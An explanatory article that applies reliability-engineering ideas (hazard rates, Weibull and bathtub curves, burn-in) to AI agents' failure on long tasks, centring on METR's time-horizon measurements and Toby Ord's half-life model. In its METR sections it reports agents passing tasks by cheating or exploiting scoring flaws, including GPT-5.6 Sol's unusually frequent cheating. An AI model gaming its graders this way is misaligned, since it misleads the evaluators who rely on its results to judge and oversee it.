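# Bathtub curves, burn-in and constant-hazard models of how AI agents fail on longer tasks

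## What do a hazard rate and a bathtub curve describe?

An AI agent is a language model with tools and a surrounding program that lets it act over many steps, for example to find and repair a fault in a large piece of software. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Some runs go wrong within the first few steps and others after hours of sound work. How the risk of failure changes over a run affects how long people should test an agent and how closely they should watch it. Reliability engineers have long studied how this risk changes over time in pumps, aircraft parts and disk drives. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, their methods go back to nineteenth-century insurers who needed to set profitable rates for insuring ships and lives.

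### Survival and hazard

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a unit is still working at age t. It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. The hazard rate h(t) is the rate at which units that have lasted to age t fail in the next moment. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, a figure for this instant that may change in the next. To obtain it, take the share of units lost between t and a slightly later age t + Δ, divide by the share still working at t, divide again by Δ, and let Δ shrink towards zero:

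h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

A hazard rate differs from a plain count of failures because it is divided by S(t). Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 drives fail in their first year, and that 10 of the 200 drives still in service fail in their tenth year. The hazard rises from about 1% to about 5% a year, even though the number of failures falls from 100 to 10.

The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up from age 0 to age t, and it gives the survival function directly:

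S(t) = exp(−H(t))

H(t) measures accumulated risk and can exceed 1. At a constant 0.01 failures per hour, it reaches 1 after 100 hours, when 37% of the units are still working, and 2 after 200 hours, when 14% are. The textbook chapter *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* explains how any one of the three functions determines the other two, so a complete survival curve also determines a hazard curve.

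Strictly, these terms apply only to the first failure of units that are not repaired. NIST uses a separate measure, the rate of occurrence of failures, for systems that return to service after repair. An agent's run fits the strict definition well enough because it ends only once, in success or failure, even if the agent makes and corrects a few mistakes.

### Constant, falling and rising hazards

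With a constant hazard λ, the survival function is the exponential curve S(t) = exp(−λt). The exponential is the only continuous distribution that is memoryless, so a unit that has survived so far has the same prospects as a new one. *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* illustrates this by contrasting a fuse with a candle. If power surges arrive at a steady rate and the fuse does not weaken, an old fuse that has not blown is as good as new, whereas a candle expected to burn for five hours is not as good as new after burning for four. According to the chapter, people often misapply the exponential curve, either because its statistics are easy or because their sample is too small to support a second parameter.

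The Weibull curve, named after the Swedish mathematician Waloddi Weibull, adds that second parameter:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), with hazard h(t) = (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1)

Here s is a scale, in the same units as t, and k is the shape. When k is below 1, the exponent k − 1 is negative and the hazard falls from infinity at age 0 towards zero. When k is 1, the exponent is zero, so the hazard is constant and the survival curve is exponential again. When k is above 1, the exponent is positive and the hazard rises from zero. Doubling a unit's age multiplies its hazard by 2^(k−1), which is about 0.71 for k = 0.5 and about 1.41 for k = 1.5.

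NIST gives the example of a car's fuel pump with k = 1.5 and s = 8,000 hours of use. At 800 hours a year, about 30% of such pumps fail within five years. Keeping the scale and changing only the shape gives the other rows of this table:

| Shape k | Hazard | Pumps failing in the first 4,000 hours | Survivors failing in the next 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls | 51% | 25% |
| 1 | constant | 39% | 39% |
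| 1.5 | rises | 30% | 48% |

By 8,000 hours, 63% of the pumps of each kind have failed, so someone who checked them only at that age could not tell the three kinds apart.

### The bathtub curve and burn-in

A Weibull hazard can rise, fall or stay constant, but it can't change direction, so no single Weibull curve describes equipment that is likely to fail when new, more reliable for a while and likely to fail again when old. Engineers describe this pattern with a bathtub curve, in which the hazard falls, levels off and then rises. They call the first phase infant mortality, by analogy with human death rates, and the last phase wear-out.

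*Probability Models in Survival Analysis* illustrates the phases with a pocket calculator. Defects in manufacture, design or components show up in the first few weeks. After a few years of use, the buttons are ready to fall off. Somebody may also drop the calculator, and if that is equally likely on any day, it adds the same amount to the hazard at every age. Hazards from independent causes add up, so several causes can together produce a bathtub curve even if none of them does alone. Tim Allen's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* gives a real example, an electromechanical device with many valves. Its early failures were mostly electrical, and its late ones were mostly in the valves.

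Burn-in means running units before release so that the weak ones fail at the manufacturer instead of reaching customers. If the burn-in lasts until age a, a unit that survives it has a probability S(t)/S(a) of still working at a later age t. For the pumps with k = 0.5 in the table above, a burn-in of 4,000 hours would cut the risk of failure over the next 4,000 hours from 51% to 25%, but about half the pumps would fail during the burn-in. At k = 1, burn-in would leave the risk unchanged, and at k = 1.5, the surviving pumps would be more likely to fail than new ones.

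### How often equipment follows the curve

Published studies suggest that real components rarely follow the bathtub curve. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines compared the curve with maintenance data in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report sponsored by the US Department of Defense. For each kind of component, they plotted the probability of failing in the next interval against age since manufacture, overhaul or repair. The plots fell into six patterns, which are restated in Reliable's trade guide *The Six Failure Patterns*. Broberg's 1973 study of Swedish aircraft and a 1982 US Navy study used the same patterns. Broberg's data were gathered after United's but before the 1978 report appeared. Most of the shares below come from Zabawski's *Failure probability curves* (2018) and Allen, and the rest are calculated by subtracting from 100%. The shares are percentages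 of the kinds of component studied, not of individual failures.

| Pattern | Two aircraft studies | US Navy, 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| A: bathtub | 3–4% | 3% |
| B: level or slowly rising, then marked wear-out | 1–2% | 17% |
| C: slow rise, no clear wear-out age | 4–5% | 3% |
| D: low when new, quick rise to a level rate | 7–11% | 6% |
| E: constant | 14–15% | 42% |
| F: infant mortality, then level or nearly so | 66–68% | 29% |

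In the United Airlines data, 89% of the components had no wear-out zone (patterns D, E and F), so replacing them at a fixed age could not have made them more reliable. These figures describe one airline's parts and are not an industry average, as Reliable notes.

The 4% may also be too low, because a record that stops early can miss a wear-out phase. Zabawski points out that infant mortality followed by a level hazard rate looks exactly like a bathtub curve until the units are run to failure. Airlines replace many parts long before that, so some of the components in pattern F may have had a wear-out phase that nobody observed. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* says that semiconductor manufacturers likewise seldom have enough failures from both early and late life to calibrate a real bathtub curve, so they estimate it with models.

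The early fall in the hazard rate can also be missing from the data. Most components in the 1982 Navy study showed no infant mortality, which Allen attributes partly to the Navy testing and running in its equipment before it enters service. Weak units had already failed by the time the records began. A flat hazard rate in service data therefore doesn't rule out a steep fall before the equipment entered service.

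Only one of the 52 types of submarine component in Allen's own sample had a bathtub curve. About 71% settled into a steady rate of failure after their early years, 12% held steady and then wore out at an identifiable age, and 17% grew gradually less reliable throughout. A component could still count as steady if its failure rate rose slowly, because Allen counted a gradual rise as wear-out only if the yearly failure rate grew by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age explained at least a tenth of the variation. At that threshold, a component would take 33 years to go from a 10% yearly failure rate to 20%.

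Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, argue on theoretical grounds that a practical hazard function is unlikely to decrease near age zero, as the left-hand side of the bathtub does. They urge great care in basing burn-in on the shape of the curve. The definitions above suggest a reason for this doubt. If the hazard fell from age zero, a unit would be at its most fragile the instant someone switched it on, and with a Weibull shape below 1 the hazard at that instant is infinite. A flaw that needs even a few minutes of heat or vibration to break a part produces a hazard that climbs briefly and then falls. Records that group failures by month or year cannot show so short a climb, so the argument does not contradict the airline figures, but it is a reason not to trust a fitted curve at ages shorter than the data can resolve.

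Hard drives provide a more recent record. The storage company Backblaze logs the drives in its data centres daily, and *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* compares its yearly failure rates by drive age as they stood in 2013, 2021 and 2025. The 2013 data came closest to a true bathtub curve, with a peak of 13.73% at three years and three months. By 2021, early failures had declined and the peak was 14.24%, at seven years and nine months. In 2025, with about 317,000 drives, the rate was roughly 1.3% in the first year of life and peaked at 4.25%, at ten years and three months. Backblaze puts the failure rate of its whole fleet for 2025 at 1.36%, so its new drives fail about as often as the rest. The 2025 curve stays low for years and rises late, nearly the reverse of what the airline found.

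Part of that change may come from how the company bought, handled and retired its drives. In its early years it bought consumer models and pulled many of them out of their casings by hand, which risked knocking them. Today it retires some drives that still work, and these leave the population without counting as failures.

### One unit and a population

Every figure in the last few paragraphs is a rate for a population. *The Bathtub Curve and Product Failure Behavior* (Wilkins, 2002) defines the bathtub curve as a picture of the lifetime of a population of products. A single unit's risk of failure over its life can differ a good deal from that curve. *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* gives the example of two healthy 11-year-old boys in the same town, who need not have the same hazard because they were born with different predispositions. The hazard for all boys of that age in the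 town is an aggregate, and a particular boy's hazard may be well above or below it.

A falling hazard curve has two possible explanations. Each unit may grow sturdier with age, as some metals harden through use, or the frailer units may fail first, leaving a sturdier group of survivors even though no unit has changed. A buyer who receives only the survivors of a burn-in has no reason to care which explanation is right. But a claim about what happens inside a unit as it ages depends on the answer, and a survival curve for the population does not show it.

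Backblaze's curve has a related weakness, because its points at different ages describe partly different drives. A drive that was ten years old by 2025 must have entered service by 2015, while the first-year figure also covers models that came out long afterwards. Reading the curve as the ageing of a typical drive means assuming that the older and newer models would have aged alike.

### What counts as age

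The letter t usually stands for time, but the formulas work for any quantity that starts at zero and grows. For a fuel pump, NIST measures t in hours of use instead of years since purchase. For an AI agent, t could be hours of operation, the number of steps taken, or the length of the task, which researchers often measure by how long a skilled person would need to do it.

The shape of the curve also depends on when the analyst resets a unit's age to zero. Allen analysed a desurger, a device with a rubber bladder. When he reset its age at unscheduled repairs and part replacements as well as at planned overhauls, the failure rate rose sharply at 133 months, which is the sudden wear-out of pattern B. The failure rate rose slowly and steadily, as in pattern C, when he reset the age only at planned overhauls, because many of the units he counted as old had newer parts.

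Changing the unit of time can alter the shape of a hazard curve as much as changing the starting point can. Suppose an agent has a constant 0.5% chance of ruining its work at each step, and the number of steps it needs grows with the square root of the time a person would take. If a one-hour task takes the agent 50 steps, a four-hour task takes it 100. The agent then succeeds on 78% of the one-hour tasks and 61% of the four-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard per hour of human time would give 37% on the four-hour tasks. Plotted against human time, the agent's results follow a Weibull curve with k = 0.5, which means a steeply falling hazard, even though the hazard per step is constant.

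## How is an AI agent's failure measured against task length?

Much of the published evidence on how AI agents fail as tasks get longer comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. This evidence measures a task's length by how long it takes a person to complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the human time of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. To calculate it, METR times people on tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results.

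### Timing the people

Time Horizon 1.1, the set of tasks that METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. According to Barry's research note for METR (March 2026), 66 of them come from SWAA, a set of very short tasks, 157 from HCAST, a larger collection, and 5 from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The shortest task takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives implementing a function and training a classifier as typical examples. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

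To set the human time, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people attempt a typical task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For the 29% of tasks with no valid timings, METR uses an expert's estimate.

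Task length is measured by how long the task takes people who are new to the problem. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster.

### Running the agents

Each agent usually attempts every task six or eight times, within limits on time and tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The scoring program marks each run as a pass or a fail.

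Staff then look for runs in which the agent passed by cheating, such as by exploiting a scoring flaw, and re-score those runs. They also check whether the agent had enough tokens to finish. A full evaluation takes roughly a thousand runs and at least one to two weeks.

### From pass rates to a horizon

METR fits a curve with two parameters to each agent's results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Under this formula, the odds of failure (the number of failures per success) are (t/h)^β. The odds are one to one when t equals h, and doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds by 2^β.

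An 80% success rate means one failure for every four successes, so the 80% horizon is the length at which (t/h)^β equals 1/4:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get the confidence interval, METR refits the curve to many random resamples of the families, tasks and runs.

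For OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figure of 25 minutes for the 80% horizon. The first is about 5.5 times the second, so β is ln 4 / ln 5.5, or about 0.8. With that slope, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.75, and the curve gives success rates of 39% on four-hour tasks and 27% on eight-hour ones. These figures date from August 2025, when METR's fit still mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β. The penalty made all the curves slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026.

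Even without the penalty, a stronger model can have a shallower curve. Barry's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply horizons of 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which puts β near 0.6. Occasional failures on very easy tasks explain part of this. The formula predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. Barry tested this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the agent's results had only improved.

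Kwa (2026), in a METR note on the metric's limits, warns that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. METR kept the formula partly because it is easy to understand. The formula is not a theory of how agents fail, and as a survival function it cannot produce a constant hazard at any value of β. The hazard falls throughout if β is 1 or less, and rises and then falls if β is greater than 1. Testing for a constant hazard therefore requires fitting other curves to the same data.

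### The newest horizons

METR has repeatedly run short of hard enough tasks. It acknowledged in its February 2026 progress report that the tasks behind its first time-horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. In Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even then, the latest models could do all but a few of the tasks.

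The confidence intervals are wide. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. A few tasks can change such an estimate substantially. When Barry left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the five RE-Bench tasks.

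The original public plot ended in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. At the same time, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), OpenAI's model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. R&D World reports three estimates of the model's time horizon, depending on how METR treated the cheating runs. Counting them as failures, METR's usual rule, gave about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

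On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They include tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

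The update also covers open-ended work that a program cannot easily score, so a grader has to judge whether a run failed. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

### Errors in the human times

Task length, the horizontal axis, is uncertain too. Barry compared people's times on the same tasks and estimated that 80% of single expert timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length. A task that one person finished in an hour could plausibly be a 20-minute task or a three-hour one. On the same assumptions, averaging four successful timings would narrow the range to a factor of about 1.6. Where METR relies on an estimate instead of a timing, 80% of the values fall within a factor of about four of the true length, and Cotra notes that long tasks have estimates more often than short ones.

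Such errors bias the estimated horizons. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Hard tasks that look shorter than they are have more effect on the 80% horizon, making it too low. Barry tried to correct both biases by adding extra noise to the data, measuring how the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this cut the 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out any reduction in the 50% horizon between 0% and 60%.

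Those corrected horizons correspond to a β of about 0.77 instead of 0.6. Noise in the human times therefore makes an agent's curve look flatter than it is, and a flatter curve is easy to mistake for evidence that the hazard falls steeply with task length.

METR leaves out failed human attempts when it measures how long tasks take, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. In the original study, people gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours, according to a review on emptysqua.re. Survival analysis would normally include such attempts, because someone who stops after five hours without an answer has shown that the task takes them more than five. Kwa accepts that including them would lengthen the measured times, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doing so raises the horizons by 28–47%.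 A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, so these errors affect a single model's curve much more than the trend across models.

### What the records leave out

METR's fit uses only whether each run succeeded, so an agent that misread the instructions at its third step counts the same as one that broke working code at its last step. According to the emptysqua.re review, agents in the original study failed only by submitting a wrong answer, which means a failed run could have gone wrong long before it ended.

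METR assigns each task a single length, the time it takes a human, so the points along the curve come from different tasks. An engineer testing pumps can watch the same batch pass 4,000 hours and then 8,000. METR's data are more like a record in which an inspector checks each pump once, and the pumps checked late are different makes from those checked early. Reading the curve as an agent's survival within a run requires assuming that a short task behaves like the first part of a longer one. This is the prefix assumption, and fitting the curve cannot test it. The success rate at a given length is also an average over tasks that may differ greatly in difficulty.

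Both ends of a possible bathtub curve are poorly covered. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes more than 30 hours, so a later rise in the hazard would go unobserved, much as wear-out does in aircraft parts that leave service early. At the short end, where agents nearly always succeed, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be allowed to have faulty scoring, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

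A horizon measures task length by how long a person would take, and METR explicitly rejects reading it as the time an agent can work alone. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours, and when it succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster than the person would. A long series of small jobs doesn't count as a long task either. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Answering unrelated customer queries for a month is likewise a series of short tasks, so an agent's horizon is weak evidence of whether it will get worse at them by the fourth week.

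The figures apply mainly to self-contained tasks with clear success criteria. In earlier follow-up work, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Kwa points out that some work is worth handing to an AI only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon does not show that it will.

### Which clock should measure an agent's age?

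| Clock | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | An expert's time for the whole task | Gives no position within a run |
| Steps | Actions the agent takes | One action may be a quick search or a whole program |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Varies with how wordy the model is |
| Clock time | Hours from start to finish | Varies with hardware and setup |

Human time is a property of the task, so it is the same for every agent and can be measured without running one. But an extra minute of human time does not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human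 time is probably a poor guide to difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Otherwise, the flat stretch would imply a hazard near zero, with agents running almost no extra risk of failure between the second minute and the thirtieth.

Measuring failure by clock time can reverse a comparison between two agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If the scores are treated as success rates and the hazard is assumed constant, Astra's failure rate is 0.80% per minute and Sol's is 0.56%. Astra fails less often on the same tasks but has a higher failure rate per minute because it works faster. METR does not report how long agents take because the time varies so much with the company serving the model and with the agent's setup.

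Steps and tokens are better for measuring when a run goes wrong, because they mark positions inside it. METR says that agents are faster than people largely because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go where a person would revise it several times. The number of steps need not grow in proportion to human time, and this alone can turn a constant hazard per step into a falling hazard per hour, as in the earlier square-root example.

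The number of steps and tokens also depends on how well the run is going. An agent that keeps failing a test and retrying uses more of both because it is already struggling. Long runs will then fail more often than short ones, even if the two-hundredth step is no riskier than the second.

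## Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR's formula always produces a hazard that changes with task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord argued that a simpler curve with a constant hazard fits the same results about as well. He began by asking why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour one, which looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. His answer was that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, so a longer task gives it more chances to fail.

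### From a chain of subtasks to a half-life

Suppose that a task consists of N subtasks, each of which would take a person d minutes. The agent has to succeed at all of them. Its chance of succeeding at each one, given that it has succeeded so far, is p. The chance of completing the whole task is then p multiplied by itself N times, or p^N. A task of length t contains t/d subtasks, so

S(t) = p^(t/d)

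The half-life h is the length at which the success rate is 1/2. Setting p^(h/d) equal to 1/2 gives p = 2^(−d/h), and putting that back into the formula removes both p and d:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

A constant failure rate λ gives an exponential survival curve with λ = ln 2 / h, where h is the agent's 50% time horizon, or half-life. For example, an agent with a 95% chance of completing each ten-minute subtask has a half-life of 135 minutes and completes 74% of one-hour tasks.

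Because d drops out, it does not matter how the task is divided. Ord gives the example of an hour of work, which could be a single task, six 10-minute tasks, or one 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks. The agent above succeeds at a 20-minute task 90% of the time and at forty 1-minute tasks in a row 81% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 74% again. In general, S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b), and exponential curves are the only continuous survival functions with this property. The subtasks can also differ in difficulty, as long as the hard and easy minutes average out over a task.

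A constant hazard is memoryless, like that of the fuse in the earlier example. If an agent with a half-life of two hours has got through six hours' worth of a task without a fatal mistake, it has an even chance of getting through the next two hours' worth, the same as at the start. Ord calls this a surprising property for a reasoning agent. By then the agent has learned something about the code, which should help, but it also has a long record to keep track of, which may hinder it. For the hazard to stay constant, such effects would have to be small or cancel out.

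The formula also implies that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 90% becomes 81%. This resolves the puzzle about the 16-hour task, because an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

### What a half-life implies for high success rates

To find the longest task that an agent completes with probability p, set 2^(−t/h) equal to p and take logarithms:

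t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The ratio of any two horizons is therefore the same for every agent. The last column of this table applies these ratios to an agent with a half-life of eight hours.

| Success rate | Task length as a share of the half-life | With an 8-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 16 hours |
| 50% | 1 | 8 hours |
| 80% | 0.322, about 1/3 | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152, about 1/7 | 1 hour 13 minutes |
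| 99% | 0.0145, about 1/69 | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144, about 1/693 | 42 seconds |

An agent that completes a full day's work half the time is thus 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person seven minutes or less. Going from 99% to 99.9%, or from 99.9% to 99.99%, divides the task length by about ten, because the risk is almost proportional to length when failures are rare. The text of Ord's paper says that tasks must be 1/70 of the 50% length for both 99% and 99.9% reliability, which contradicts its formula. The version on Ord's website has the correct figure for 99.9%, about 1/700.

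### How well the curve fits

METR's original paper did not compare its formula with any alternative. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's plots of six agents' results. They fitted better than METR's curves for some agents and worse for others, and he judged the two about equal overall. He preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve and has one free parameter instead of two.

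Both curves can easily fit data like these equally well. If an exponential curve and a curve of METR's type agree at the 50% and 80% horizons, they also nearly agree on tasks an eighth as long as the 50% horizon, where the exponential gives a success rate of 92% and the other curve gives 93%. At four times the 50% horizon, the rates are 6% and 16%, but a handful of tasks could not reveal that difference. Ord's preference for the simpler curve is reasonable when the data cannot distinguish the two, but it is not evidence that the hazard is constant.

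The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is a sharper test, because the half-life model fixes it at 0.32 for every agent. The best agent in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the results. The ratios for later models are further from 0.32. The table below adds METR's figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, as tdo reported them in August 2025, and Barry's figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

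| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 3 h 51 min |

All four ratios fall below 0.32, so these agents fail on short tasks more often than they would at a constant hazard. METR ran the models on largely the same tasks, so the four ratios are not independent tests. Part of the shortfall is an artefact, because METR's mistaken penalty on steep slopes lowered the first three ratios and errors in the human times lower all four. Barry's correction for the errors in human times raises the ratio for Opus 4.6 to about 0.17, still only about half of what the half-life model predicts.

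METR also plotted how often people succeeded at tasks of different lengths, and Ord himself found that a constant hazard fit those results poorly. People succeeded at about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have been about 25% at 3 hours, 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours, but at 12 hours it was still above 20%.

Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting subtasks that went wrong, which would point to an important weakness in current AI. Another possible explanation is that the plot pools people of differing ability. If half of them had a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half 10 hours, each person would have a constant hazard, yet the group would succeed 51% of the time at 1.5 hours and 22% at 12 hours, because nearly all the successes on long tasks would come from the more able half. METR fits a separate curve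 to each agent, so the agents' curves do not mix abilities, although Ord notes that mixing easier and harder tasks could have a similar effect.

Some of the people in METR's study also failed because they gave up or ran out of time, not necessarily because they left a mistake uncorrected. The human curve is therefore weak evidence that people recover from mistakes better than agents do.

### Does the fit reveal how agents fail?

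Ord took the fit as indirect evidence of why agents fail. He suggested that long tasks are sequences of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are therefore not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The claim about recovery does not follow from the shape of the curve. Suppose one agent makes a mistake every two hours of human time on average and never repairs any, while another makes one every 12 minutes and repairs 90% of them. Both average one unrepaired mistake every two hours, so both have a half-life of about 83 minutes and the same success curve. An exponential curve gives only the rate of unrepaired mistakes, so finding out how many mistakes an agent made and fixed requires examining its runs.

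METR's results for repeated runs cast doubt on the chain model itself. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were an independent chain of steps, with the same odds on every task of a given length, GPT-5's half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes would give it a success rate of between 40% and 63% on these tasks. Over six runs, it would then get the same result every time on at most about 7% of the tasks, whereas METR found this on about two-thirds.

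So whether GPT-5 succeeds depends heavily on the particular task, and much less on luck during the run than the simplest version of the chain implies. These results better fit a version in which the agent cannot do certain kinds of subtask at all. If 5% of ten-minute subtasks are of those kinds, the average success rate falls along the same exponential curve as before, with a half-life of 135 minutes, because longer tasks are more likely to contain at least one of them. But on any one task, the agent either succeeds on every run or fails on every run.

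The two versions call for different remedies. If the agent makes mistakes at random, running it again or checking its work may help, but if it lacks a skill the task requires, another run will fail at the same place. We can't distinguish these cases from the success curve alone, but GPT-5's mixed results on a third of the tasks suggest that both occur.

It is also doubtful that METR's tasks are chains in the sense the derivation needs. METR chooses tasks that people cannot easily split into independent pieces. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The formula can hold even if the subtasks depend on each other, because p is the chance of success given that everything so far has gone well. However, the rule S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b) treats each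 half of a 16-hour task as an eight-hour task, which is a stronger form of the prefix assumption. A debugging task may well get harder as the obvious faults disappear, or easier once the agent understands the system.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is more direct evidence against a constant hazard per minute of human time. An agent with a half-life of 30 minutes should succeed at 95% of two-minute tasks and 50% of half-hour tasks, but the flat stretch implies that the two rates are nearly equal. The chain model could still be right if half-hour tasks contained about as many difficult subtasks as two-minute tasks, but then the half-life couldn't be a fixed number of minutes.

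Ord claimed only that the hazard seemed roughly constant and that the data did not justify assuming a systematic rise or fall. He offered the exponential curve partly as a baseline, so that departures from it might show what agents were doing wrong or right. He called the results merely suggestive and asked for a formal comparison with METR's formula.

Ord also left open whether the half-life model applies to other kinds of task. METR's tasks could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents, and had lax resource limits. The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI, since people quickly solve some spatial puzzles that defeat AI, while AI quickly does rote mathematics that would take people extremely long. In February 2026, after seeing a new analysis, Ord wrote in a note added to his essay that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate.

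### How long before agents become reliable?

In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. A constant hazard would explain the match, because halving it doubles the horizon at every success rate. This link does not hold for every curve shape, although Ord claims it does in his website version. With a Weibull shape of 0.5, halving the hazard at every length quadruples every horizon. Equal doubling times show that the success curve is stretching sideways without changing shape. A curve of any shape can do that, so the match is no evidence that the hazard is constant.

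Ord used the half-life model to forecast how long the horizons for higher success rates would lag behind the 50% horizon. In this model, the 80% horizon is about 1/3.1 of the 50% horizon, so it must double 1.6 times to reach the current 50% horizon. At METR's estimated doubling time of seven months, this takes about 11 months. Ord's rounded lags for higher success rates were two years for 90%, four for 99% and six for 99.9%.

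Progress has since sped up. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The 3.6 months (about 110 days) that Faisal reported in November lies between the two. The table recalculates the lags without Ord's rounding.

| Success rate | Doublings needed | Lag if horizons double every 7 months | Lag if they double every 3.6 months |
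|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 2.7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 66 months | 34 months |

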